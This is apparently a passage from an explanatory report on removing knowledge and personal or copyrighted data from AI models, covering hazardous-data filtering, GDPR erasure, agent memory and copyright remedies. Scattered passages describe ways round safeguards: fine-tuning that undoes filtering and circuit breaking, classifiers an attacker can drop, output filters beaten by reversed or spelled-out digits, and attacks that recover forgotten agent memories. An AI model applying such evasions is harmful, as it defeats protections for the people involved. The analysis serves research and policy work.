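In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its models getting better at hacking as it trained them further. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

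It tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

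The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. One explanation is that a model good at reading and writing code can work out attacks without having studied them. Another is that the cuts came too late. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, and Moonshot did not repeat the first, longest phase of training, so whatever K3 learned about security in that phase was still in the parameters. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A filter applied from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would have tested the first one.

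Refusals would not necessarily have compensated for the difference. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. On a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5.

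Other disclosures in 2026 are less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

### Where harmless knowledge ends

The most common objection to removal is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Making vaccines and making biological weapons require some of the same virology, and defending a network requires knowing how people attack one. Any boundary between the two will therefore misclassify some material. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues has a precision of 44% at a setting that catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing single tokens instead of whole documents, because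 useful documents often contain unwanted passages.

Some researchers think removal can make a model less safe. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that a model needs knowledge of a hazardous subject to recognise which requests to refuse. Its method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text and later trains the model to refuse such content. Across five models, this gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than the other methods tested. But the knowledge stays in the parameters by design, so the method offers little protection once an attacker can fine-tune the model.

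O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two findings. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic language had sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, so a few examples in the prompt can bring it out. Exact scientific facts are hard to guess and come from a small share of the training documents. On this view, filtering should work for facts but not for tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

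However, a capable model may be able to work out some of what a filter removed from the facts that remain. *Deep Ignorance* does little to rule this out, because its filtered models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version got about half of WMDP's biology questions right. A model that can reason through unfamiliar problems for hours might need far fewer of the missing papers, and Kimi's score of 81% is consistent with this. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them.

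Removing hazardous knowledge can also make a model less useful to defenders. Moonshot cut its model's hacking ability without trying to eliminate it, partly because it believes open models help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. Modules such as those in GRAM offer a compromise for models behind an interface, where a company can decide who gets which version. Another compromise is a filtered model with a separate library of hazardous papers, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest opening only to trusted users. This makes deliberate use of ununlearning, since the library supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. Neither arrangement helps a defender who relies on a public open-weight model.

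Methods that filter information about viruses out of training data work just as well on political content. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that keyword lists can remove historical events, and that better classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Someone who alters widely used public data can affect models whose developers don't know about the change. Publishing what a filter removes would make such abuse easier to notice, but for hazardous biology the list could help an attacker. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed.

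### Removal as one layer of defence

Supporters of filtering, who don't claim that it is enough by itself, reply to these objections that each safeguard only has to stop some of the attacks that get past the others. If an output classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests and the model can usefully answer only 10% of those, 1% of dangerous requests succeed. This argument is strong for a model behind an interface, because the attacker has to get past the classifier without seeing it and can't fine-tune the missing knowledge back in.

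The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and for open-weight models they often don't. An attacker can leave out the classifier, and the same few hours of fine-tuning that weaken a filtered model also undo circuit breaking. Filtering still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a large collection of specialist texts instead of a handful of arbitrary ones. That could stop an amateur who wants a model to supply expertise they lack, but it would do less against a laboratory that already has the papers and the people to choose them.

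## Erasure of personal data under privacy law

Marta may also have a legal right to what she is asking for. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Her phone number is personal data, and so is each stored web page that connects it with her. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the trained model contains personal data too. If it doesn't, the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't require the company to change the model's parameters.

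### Whether a model contains personal data

In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state regulator, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that storing a trained model does not count as processing personal data. It reasoned that a model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). People can still demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

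The problem with this argument is that a phone number in a compressed file isn't readable either, yet anyone with the right program can recover it. Marta's number can be recovered in much the same way from a model that gives its last seven digits a probability near 1. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Hamburg view fits the typical web page better, since models don't memorize most pages verbatim.

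In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that whether a model is anonymous must be decided case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that someone could extract the data of people in the training set from the model or that users could obtain such data through their prompts. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with tests such as membership inference and attempts to extract training text.

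A lot then depends on which prompts people are likely to use. In *Language models with and without personal data*, the Swiss law firm VISCHER calls the prompt the key to identification and argues that the likelihood of anyone using that prompt has to be judged for each application. Many people might ask a chatbot for Marta's number, but few would type in the first half of her old bicycle ad, and anyone who could do that probably has the ad already.

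This test matches none of the technical definitions of unlearning. It doesn't require the model to resemble a retrained one, so a model would pass if it kept only a trace too faint to reveal anything about Marta. But a model that refuses to give her number could fail if simply rewording the request extracts it, and an open-weight model could fail if brief fine-tuning does.

### What Article 17 requires

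Article 17 of the GDPR gives Marta a right to erasure only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data, she has withdrawn her consent, she has successfully objected to the processing, or the processing was unlawful. Companies that collect web pages for training usually rely on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the company's. Marta would therefore object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company would have to stop processing her data unless it had compelling reasons that override hers. It has one month to respond, plus two more if the request is complex.

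The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, legal claims, and archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair. These exceptions might protect a news report about a politician's conviction but are unlikely to protect a private phone number in an expired ad.

Each demand has a different technical counterpart:

| Legal demand | Technical counterpart | What can remain |
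|---|---|---|
| Erase the stored data | Deletion from the dataset | The effect on models already trained |
| Stop using the data for training | Exclusion from later training runs | The same |
| Erase personal data in the model, if it contains any | Removal from the parameters | Facts the model can infer |
| Stop or correct a false statement | Suppression in the outputs | Whatever the parameters hold |

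The third demand is the hardest to meet. Bogen and colleagues consider it an extreme reading of Article 17 to require erasing a whole model because one person asked. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and filters for everyday use. This division is reasonable in principle, but a company with a conventionally trained language model has no exact or certified method other than retraining.

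### Search results as a precedent for suppression

European courts have already accepted suppression as a form of erasure for search engines. Since a 2014 ruling of the EU Court of Justice, people have been able to make Google remove certain links from the results for their name. The linked page stays online, and other search terms can still lead to it.

In 2019 the court held that EU law did not require Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide, as the French regulator had ordered. Google had to remove them from the versions for all EU member states and, where necessary, take measures that prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them by searching for the person's name. A determined user might still get around those measures, so the court did not require perfect suppression.

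A company could argue by analogy that it has done enough if its chatbot no longer answers questions about Marta's number. The analogy is imperfect, because Google linked to pages that other people had published, whereas the AI company chose the training data and produced the parameters itself. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that the European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a "very large search engine". That makes the comparison more natural, but the classification comes from the Digital Services Act and doesn't settle what the GDPR requires.

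### California's deletion right

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, with one possible extension of another 45. Under an amendment in force since 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. European regulators are divided on this point.

This would probably not help Marta, because the deletion right covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the company took her number from other people's websites. The act also excludes much publicly available information. Someone who had typed their own number into the chatbot would have a stronger claim.

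A separate California law covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check a state-run system for deletion requests at least every 45 days. The law doesn't apply to an AI developer that doesn't sell such data.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The Commission's draft would have narrowed the definition of personal data and added an Article 88c naming legitimate interest as a legal ground for developing and operating AI. It would also have required developers who found sensitive data, such as health records, in a dataset or model to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have had to keep the data out of the outputs instead, which is close to suppression.

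The member states first resisted the new article. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported a draft that rejected it. The article was back in the common position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the position would allow AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object.

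The privacy organisation noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that the text would presume the company's interest is stronger, and that the safeguards only repeat existing duties. If noyb is right, Marta could still object to the use of her pages, but would find it harder to argue that the training was unlawful from the start.

None of this is law as of early December 2026. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to simpler AI rules in June, but those were a separate proposal.

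### What regulators have accepted

Regulators' early cases dealt mostly with datasets and outputs. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. Before it would lift the block, it required OpenAI, among other things, to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it could not correct such errors at the time and offered erasure, and the service returned in April. In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court over the training of its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using personal data from EU users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. Neither outcome required a developer to show that a particular person's data had been removed from a model's parameters.

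False statements are harder to deal with, because there may be nothing to delete. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not block the wrong date without blocking everything else about the person.

A second complaint concerns a Norwegian man. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) reports that ChatGPT claimed he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison, and included details that resembled his real life. noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, and by October 2026 the case was with the Irish regulator. The accusation need not have appeared in any training text, so there may be no forget set, and a model retrained without any page about him might invent something equally bad.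 He needs the claim suppressed in the model's output. Jansen and Meyerdierks also ask whether an invented statement is personal data at all, and say the answer depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

### Marta's request, step by step

If the company accepts Marta's request, it first has to find the pages. She can point to the choir page and her own ad, but she may not know about the copy or the forum post. In *Technologist Roundtable*, Gray and Smith (2025) summarise a discussion between researchers and data protection regulators in which experts described this problem for home addresses, which people write in many ways. Searching for the number in several formats would probably find all four pages. The company could then remove the number from the forum post and keep the rest of what the friend wrote. It would also have to check newly collected pages for the number, since another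 copy of the ad could reintroduce it.

The company could remove the data from the model itself only at the next full retraining. If it retrained every year, a request arriving at a random time would wait six months on average, far beyond the usual one-month deadline. The wait could be much longer if developers update existing base models instead of training new ones, because an updated model would keep whatever the old one had stored. An expert at the roundtable expected developers to do this more often.

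In the meantime, the company can filter the model's outputs. According to Gray and Smith, most developers were doing this in 2025, while unlearning remained mainly a research subject. But the company must keep the number on file for the filter to work, a problem that firms with do-not-call lists also have.

The company could store a hash, a scrambled code computed from the number, and compare it with the hash of every number the chatbot is about to output. But there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tries a billion per second could recover the number from its hash in ten seconds at most. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this for anyone who doesn't have the key, but the company does have it and could still work out the number.

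The filter also needs a rule for when to act. If it blocks the digits everywhere and the phone company later reassigns the number to a plumber, the chatbot can't give customers the plumber's number. If it acts only when Marta's name appears nearby, it will miss a reply containing only the number. A user might also get around either rule by asking for the digits in reverse order or spelled out as words.

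### The memory of an AI agent

Many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, so the number may also be in the memory of an assistant that Marta's friend uses. This memory is an ordinary data store outside the model's parameters, so an engineer can delete the number as from any database. Getting the assistant to delete it on request is less straightforward.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, and models that reread the whole conversation, on 135 requests to forget something. A request passed only if the assistant no longer revealed the fact, even under five kinds of attack, and still remembered unrelated facts and could learn similar new ones. The researchers also ran each conversation without the request to check that the system had stored the fact. The best combination of memory system and language model passed two of the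 135 requests, and most passed none.

This is a strict standard, but the systems also did badly on the basic test of whether the fact was gone. With one OpenAI model, they passed between 8.5% and 37.9% of the time. The system with the highest figure also lost much that it should have kept, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. The simplest memory system couldn't delete anything and stored the request to forget as another note. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, assistants often gave the new value, but attacks could still recover the old one.

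These failures look easier to fix than failures to unlearn data from a model's parameters. A developer could give the assistant a working delete function and link every summary to the conversation it came from. But the test covered only requests from the assistant's own user. Marta can't delete data from her friend's account, so she would have to ask the friend or the company. Xie and colleagues add that agents that use other tools can leave copies in caches, logs and external services.

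### Facts inferred from similar people

Some requests in that test concerned facts that the user had never stated but that could be inferred from other facts in memory. Deleting those other facts would at least remove the basis for the inference. That isn't possible when the model infers something about a person from data about other people.

The health guess that Bogen and colleagues describe may not depend on Marta's own pages. If 12% of the people like her in the training data have diabetes, the model may put her chance of having it at about 12%, with or without those pages. Even differential privacy allows this, since it limits only what a model can learn from her own records.

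The estimate becomes information about Marta once somebody applies it to her. The EU Court of Justice has held that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data, so she could probably demand that the company erase a stored note saying she is likely to be diabetic. The company could also stop its chatbot from guessing at the health of named private individuals. Her claim to have the pattern in the parameters erased is much weaker, because the pattern describes a population. California's law counts inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information, but its deletion right appears not to cover them, because a company does not collect them from the person they concern.

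The people whose records the model learned this pattern from could also ask for deletion. If a few of these many thousands of people did, the estimate for Marta would stay at about 12%.

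## Copyright remedies and the deletion of whole models

Copyright law would not help Marta, because a phone number is a fact and copyright covers only how an author expresses something. Novelists, songwriters and news agencies can rely on it, and some have asked courts for remedies beyond money. If a model that has memorized a novel is a copy of that novel, distributing the model may infringe copyright, and a court may be able to order the model destroyed.

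### Whether a model can be a copy

Two European courts reached apparently opposite conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025. In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI partly over the use of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew that part of the claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted works infringes copyright.

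Getty still argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering the model's parameters for download there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an "article" can be intangible under the relevant law, but held that an article is an infringing copy only while it contains a copy. She described the model as something "which never contains or stores those copies" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*), so training it on Getty's pictures did not make it an infringing copy.

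GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, brought the Munich case over lyrics by nine authors that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reproduce. The court found that the memorized lyrics in the models were copies. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could still produce them in recognisable form. German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, Meese (2025) explains that the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to the training itself.

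The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because each court asked whether the model before it contained the work, and they differed mainly in their answers. Under this approach, one model can be a copy of some works and not of others. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of *1984* but almost none of *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B, so the model would be a copy of the first novel and probably not of the second.

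### A hundred attempts at a song

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), Suno had copied recordings of six well-known songs from YouTube and trained on them in the United States. GEMA's side entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, in some cases more than 100 times, and obtained music in which the court recognised the original.

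Suno replied that its parameters hold only general patterns and that GEMA's prompts had steered the model to the result. The court rejected both arguments. It found that versions of the model stored on German servers had memorized the songs, and it held Suno responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple and open-ended. It also applied US law to the training and decided that fair use, an exception for some unlicensed copying, did not cover it. Only collecting societies can use the rule that let a German court judge acts committed in the United States.

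Suno's first argument is right about most training data, which leaves almost no verbatim trace. It is wrong about works that the model can reproduce at length, since that information has to be stored somewhere. Repeated prompting is a poor test of the second argument, because lyrics partly determine the rhythm of a tune and someone who generates 100 versions can pick the closest. To measure how much of the resemblance comes from the lyrics alone, GEMA could have run the same prompts on a model that never trained on the songs, or prompted Suno's model with the lyrics of equally famous songs missing from its training data.

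### The Delhi ruling and the appeals

In July 2026 the Delhi High Court (2026) ruled on the Indian news agency ANI's request for a temporary order against OpenAI. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that OpenAI admitted storing ANI's articles at least temporarily during training. The court held that such storage is copying even if the company later deletes the files, but provisionally accepted that it was "fair dealing", an exception in Indian copyright law. Geist (2026) stresses in *From CCH to ChatGPT* that the ruling is not final.

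The court left memorization for the trial because ANI's evidence could not show it. The articles in ANI's examples were newer than the models' training data, so ChatGPT had apparently found them through a live web search. Even prompts designed to extract ANI's text did not produce substantial copies. In the first Munich case, by contrast, ordinary prompts produced lyrics word for word.

None of these rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorization inside a model counts as reproduction. That appeal was still pending when the court ruled against Suno, which can also appeal. In London, Smith allowed Getty to challenge her reading of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places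 the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, evidence about what a model's parameters contain would matter much less in Britain.

An adviser to the EU Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court does not have to follow that advice.

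### Money, injunctions and destroyed files

Most copyright cases that succeed end in payment. The largest payment so far over AI training came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the maker of Claude. A US judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any models.

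Destroying source files prevents a company from training on them again, but it does not undo the changes that training has already made to the model's parameters. It can even hinder removal, because several exact methods need the data to subtract or replay its effect. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, adds that if a company keeps its old models, it can use them to help train new ones, so it may lose little by giving up the files.

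An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can cover a model's behaviour. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that in the first GEMA case, the court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and disclose information about it, and left the amount of damages for later.

Claimants have found it harder to get an order before trial. In March 2025 a US judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics while a lawsuit by music publishers continued. The publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair, and the scope of the order they wanted was unclear. The two sides had already agreed that Anthropic would keep using filters to suppress reproduced lyrics during the case.

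The Delhi High Court also refused ANI's request, partly because ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which the court took as a sign that money would be adequate compensation. ANI could also have blocked OpenAI's web crawler but had not. The judge thought an order would be against the public interest because it would harm millions of ChatGPT users.

### The power to destroy a model

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which" such copies may be reproduced. The provision was written with articles such as printing plates in mind, but it arguably covers a model that can reproduce a novel. A US claimant might therefore not need to establish that a model is itself a copy. The *New York Times* relies on section 503(b) in its lawsuit against OpenAI, where it asks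 the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

The power is discretionary. Wilf-Townsend explains that before using it, a judge must consider whether the claimant has suffered irreparable harm, whether money would be inadequate, which side would suffer more from the decision, and what the public interest requires.

Model deletion began as a remedy in consumer protection. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users to obtain their data, and ordered the company to destroy the data and any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from it. In 2021 the FTC applied the same remedy to Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures and kept photos from closed accounts. A 2022 order against the company formerly called Weight Watchers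 applied the remedy to data from children.

Later orders covered the camera maker Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and several data brokers. The latest order in Wilf-Townsend's account dates from January 2025. Ring had to delete its models only if this was technically feasible, and the FTC did not always ask for models to be deleted. A 2023 order let Amazon keep models trained on children's voice recordings that it should have deleted, but barred it from using deleted recordings in future models.

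Almost no law has developed around the FTC's model deletion orders, because companies accepted them in settlements and nobody has challenged the agency's authority to impose them. A general language model is also a much harder case than the models in those settlements, which were fairly specialised and owed much of their value to the disputed data.

### When deletion is out of proportion

The case for deleting a model is that if a company can pay a fine and keep the model, it may still profit from breaking the law. Deleting only the training data does not stop the model from reproducing that data or drawing inferences from it. Deleting the model also means a court does not have to put a price on a loss of privacy, which courts often find difficult.

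Wilf-Townsend accepts these advantages but objects to the words "in whole or in part", which amount to a "no bad bytes" rule. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, which would be about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on. If using his works had been illegal, the rule would still require destroying the whole model, as it would for a single 500-word blog post. Anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

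FTC officials have called model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits. But disgorgement covers only the profit that a wrong produced. Wilf-Townsend therefore proposes that a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. Otherwise, the judge should consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model will keep causing, and whether a milder order would work.

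The article's closest comparison is to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small, removal is expensive and the builder did not know about it. A developer who relied on a supplier's assurance that a dataset was legal is in much the same position. The comparison fails if the developer knowingly downloaded books from a pirate site, or if the model keeps reproducing the claimant's work.

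Proportionality also depends on how many authors sue together. Removing one novel from the training data would barely change a large model, but removing all novels might damage it badly. Marta's four pages present the same difficulty. Wilf-Townsend suggests handling such claims together, for example in a class action. That seems right, because 100,000 separate rulings could each find that the author contributed almost nothing.

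Deleting an open-weight model may do little for the claimant. A court could order Meta to delete Llama, but the order would generally not bind people who have already downloaded it.

### Unlearning as a middle remedy

An order to unlearn the disputed works would fall between a fine and the destruction of the model in severity. In the United States, the phrase "other reasonable disposition" arguably allows such an order, and judges are supposed to order no more than the harm requires. Wilf-Townsend lists unlearning among the alternatives to deletion, along with filters and further fine-tuning, but notes that these methods work only partly.

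One obstacle is specifying what the model should stop doing. An unlearning method needs a number to minimise, but no formula computes "substantial similarity", the judgement about whether one work takes too much of another's protected expression, on which infringement usually depends. Wilf-Townsend asks whether a text should count if it is 90% identical to a protected one, or 80%, and whether it matters which part differs. The amount of shared wording is an unreliable measure, because a parody may lawfully borrow a lot and a close retelling can infringe with few words in common.

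An engineer can train a model not to recite long passages, but this doesn't stop it from retelling the work. Training it to avoid the subject restricts more than copyright protects, because anyone may state the facts in a news report or describe the plot of a novel in their own words. Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter, and it then described him as a British actor, a result that J. K. Rowling has no right to under copyright law.

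The other obstacle is that suppressing a model's outputs leaves the copy in its parameters. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences and retraining future versions. Filters fit the ruling worst, because if the memorized lyrics in the parameters are an unlawful copy, blocking the outputs doesn't end that part of the infringement.

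The outcome is less certain for heuristic unlearning. OpenAI could argue that a model that no longer produces the lyrics when asked doesn't contain them in the court's sense. GEMA could respond by rounding the parameters to 4 bits or fine-tuning the model on a few other songs, then asking for the lyrics again. If they came back, they had been in the model all along, and GEMA could argue that a copy is still a copy when it is hard to access. The court would have to decide how much effort a user may need before a memorized text stops counting as a copy. European privacy regulators face the same question with personal data.

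Successful removal would have legal value under the reasoning in the Getty case, because an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. Removal would not erase liability for earlier copying.

For a conventionally trained model, a more practical order would resemble the one against Amazon. The company could keep its current model, with filters, until its next full training run, which would have to exclude the disputed works. The order would also need to bar the company from training the new model on the old one's outputs, which could pass on material from those works. Even then, the new model might learn protected material from other people's quotations and pictures, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse.

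A judge who doesn't want to supervise any of this could instead impose the compulsory licence Wilf-Townsend describes, under which the company pays whenever its model produces something close enough to the protected work. A high fee would give the company a reason to find the best technical solution itself. The first obstacle remains, because someone would still have to define "close enough" and count the outputs.

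### Attribution as proof of copying

To prove infringement, a claimant has to show copying as well as similarity, because two people can write the same thing independently. Data attribution seems well suited to showing this, since it aims to determine whether the model would have produced the output without the claimant's work. If so, a developer could argue that the output was not copied from that work.

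The argument fails when there are several copies, as with Marta's pages. If 50 websites quote the same song, a test that removes one page at a time would show that the model copied from nobody, not even the songwriter. Removing only the official edition of a novel has the same flaw, because the text may also have reached the model through pirated editions and fan sites, which are still copies of the novel even if they were made from other copies. The test would have to remove every text that took the protected wording from the author, and finding them all is usually impossible.

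A high influence score doesn't prove copying either. A detective novel may make a model's own detective story more likely because the model learned the conventions of the genre from it, and copyright does not protect a genre. Attribution methods also give conflicting results, so each side in a lawsuit could probably find one that supports its case.

Simpler evidence is usually better than training-data attribution. In the Suno case, nobody disputed that the songs were in the training data, and the court compared them with the outputs. If a developer denies having used a work, inspecting the dataset can settle whether it did, and a long word-for-word match is strong evidence even without an influence score. Attribution can still help lawyers decide which of a billion documents to read.

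### Paying authors by influence

When US courts order a wrongdoer to give up profits, they accept a reasonable approximation of the amount and do not require that the profit would have been zero without the wrong. An attribution method could therefore help divide money even if it cannot predict how a retrained model would behave.

The simplest rule would be to pay each source in proportion to the amount of its text. A novel of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, roughly one hundred-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. If a developer divided $1 billion a year among all its sources, the novelist would get about $10 a year. The $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement is larger because it settles piracy claims, for which US law allows fixed damages regardless of a book's value to the model.

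Copyright owners could be paid according to how much a model relies on their texts. The Shapley value is an obvious way to calculate these payments, but it also rewards reposting, so a payment scheme would first have to merge duplicates and establish who owns each text. Paying for each answer separately would require an attribution calculation every time, and the choice of method would determine who got the money.

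Licensing songs before training avoids the need to calculate how much each one affected the model. Just before the Suno ruling, GEMA launched a licensed collection of about 178,000 sound files for developers of music generators, and Reed Smith reports that it already had its first customer. The developer pays an agreed price for the whole collection, and the rights holders can divide the money by any rule they accept.
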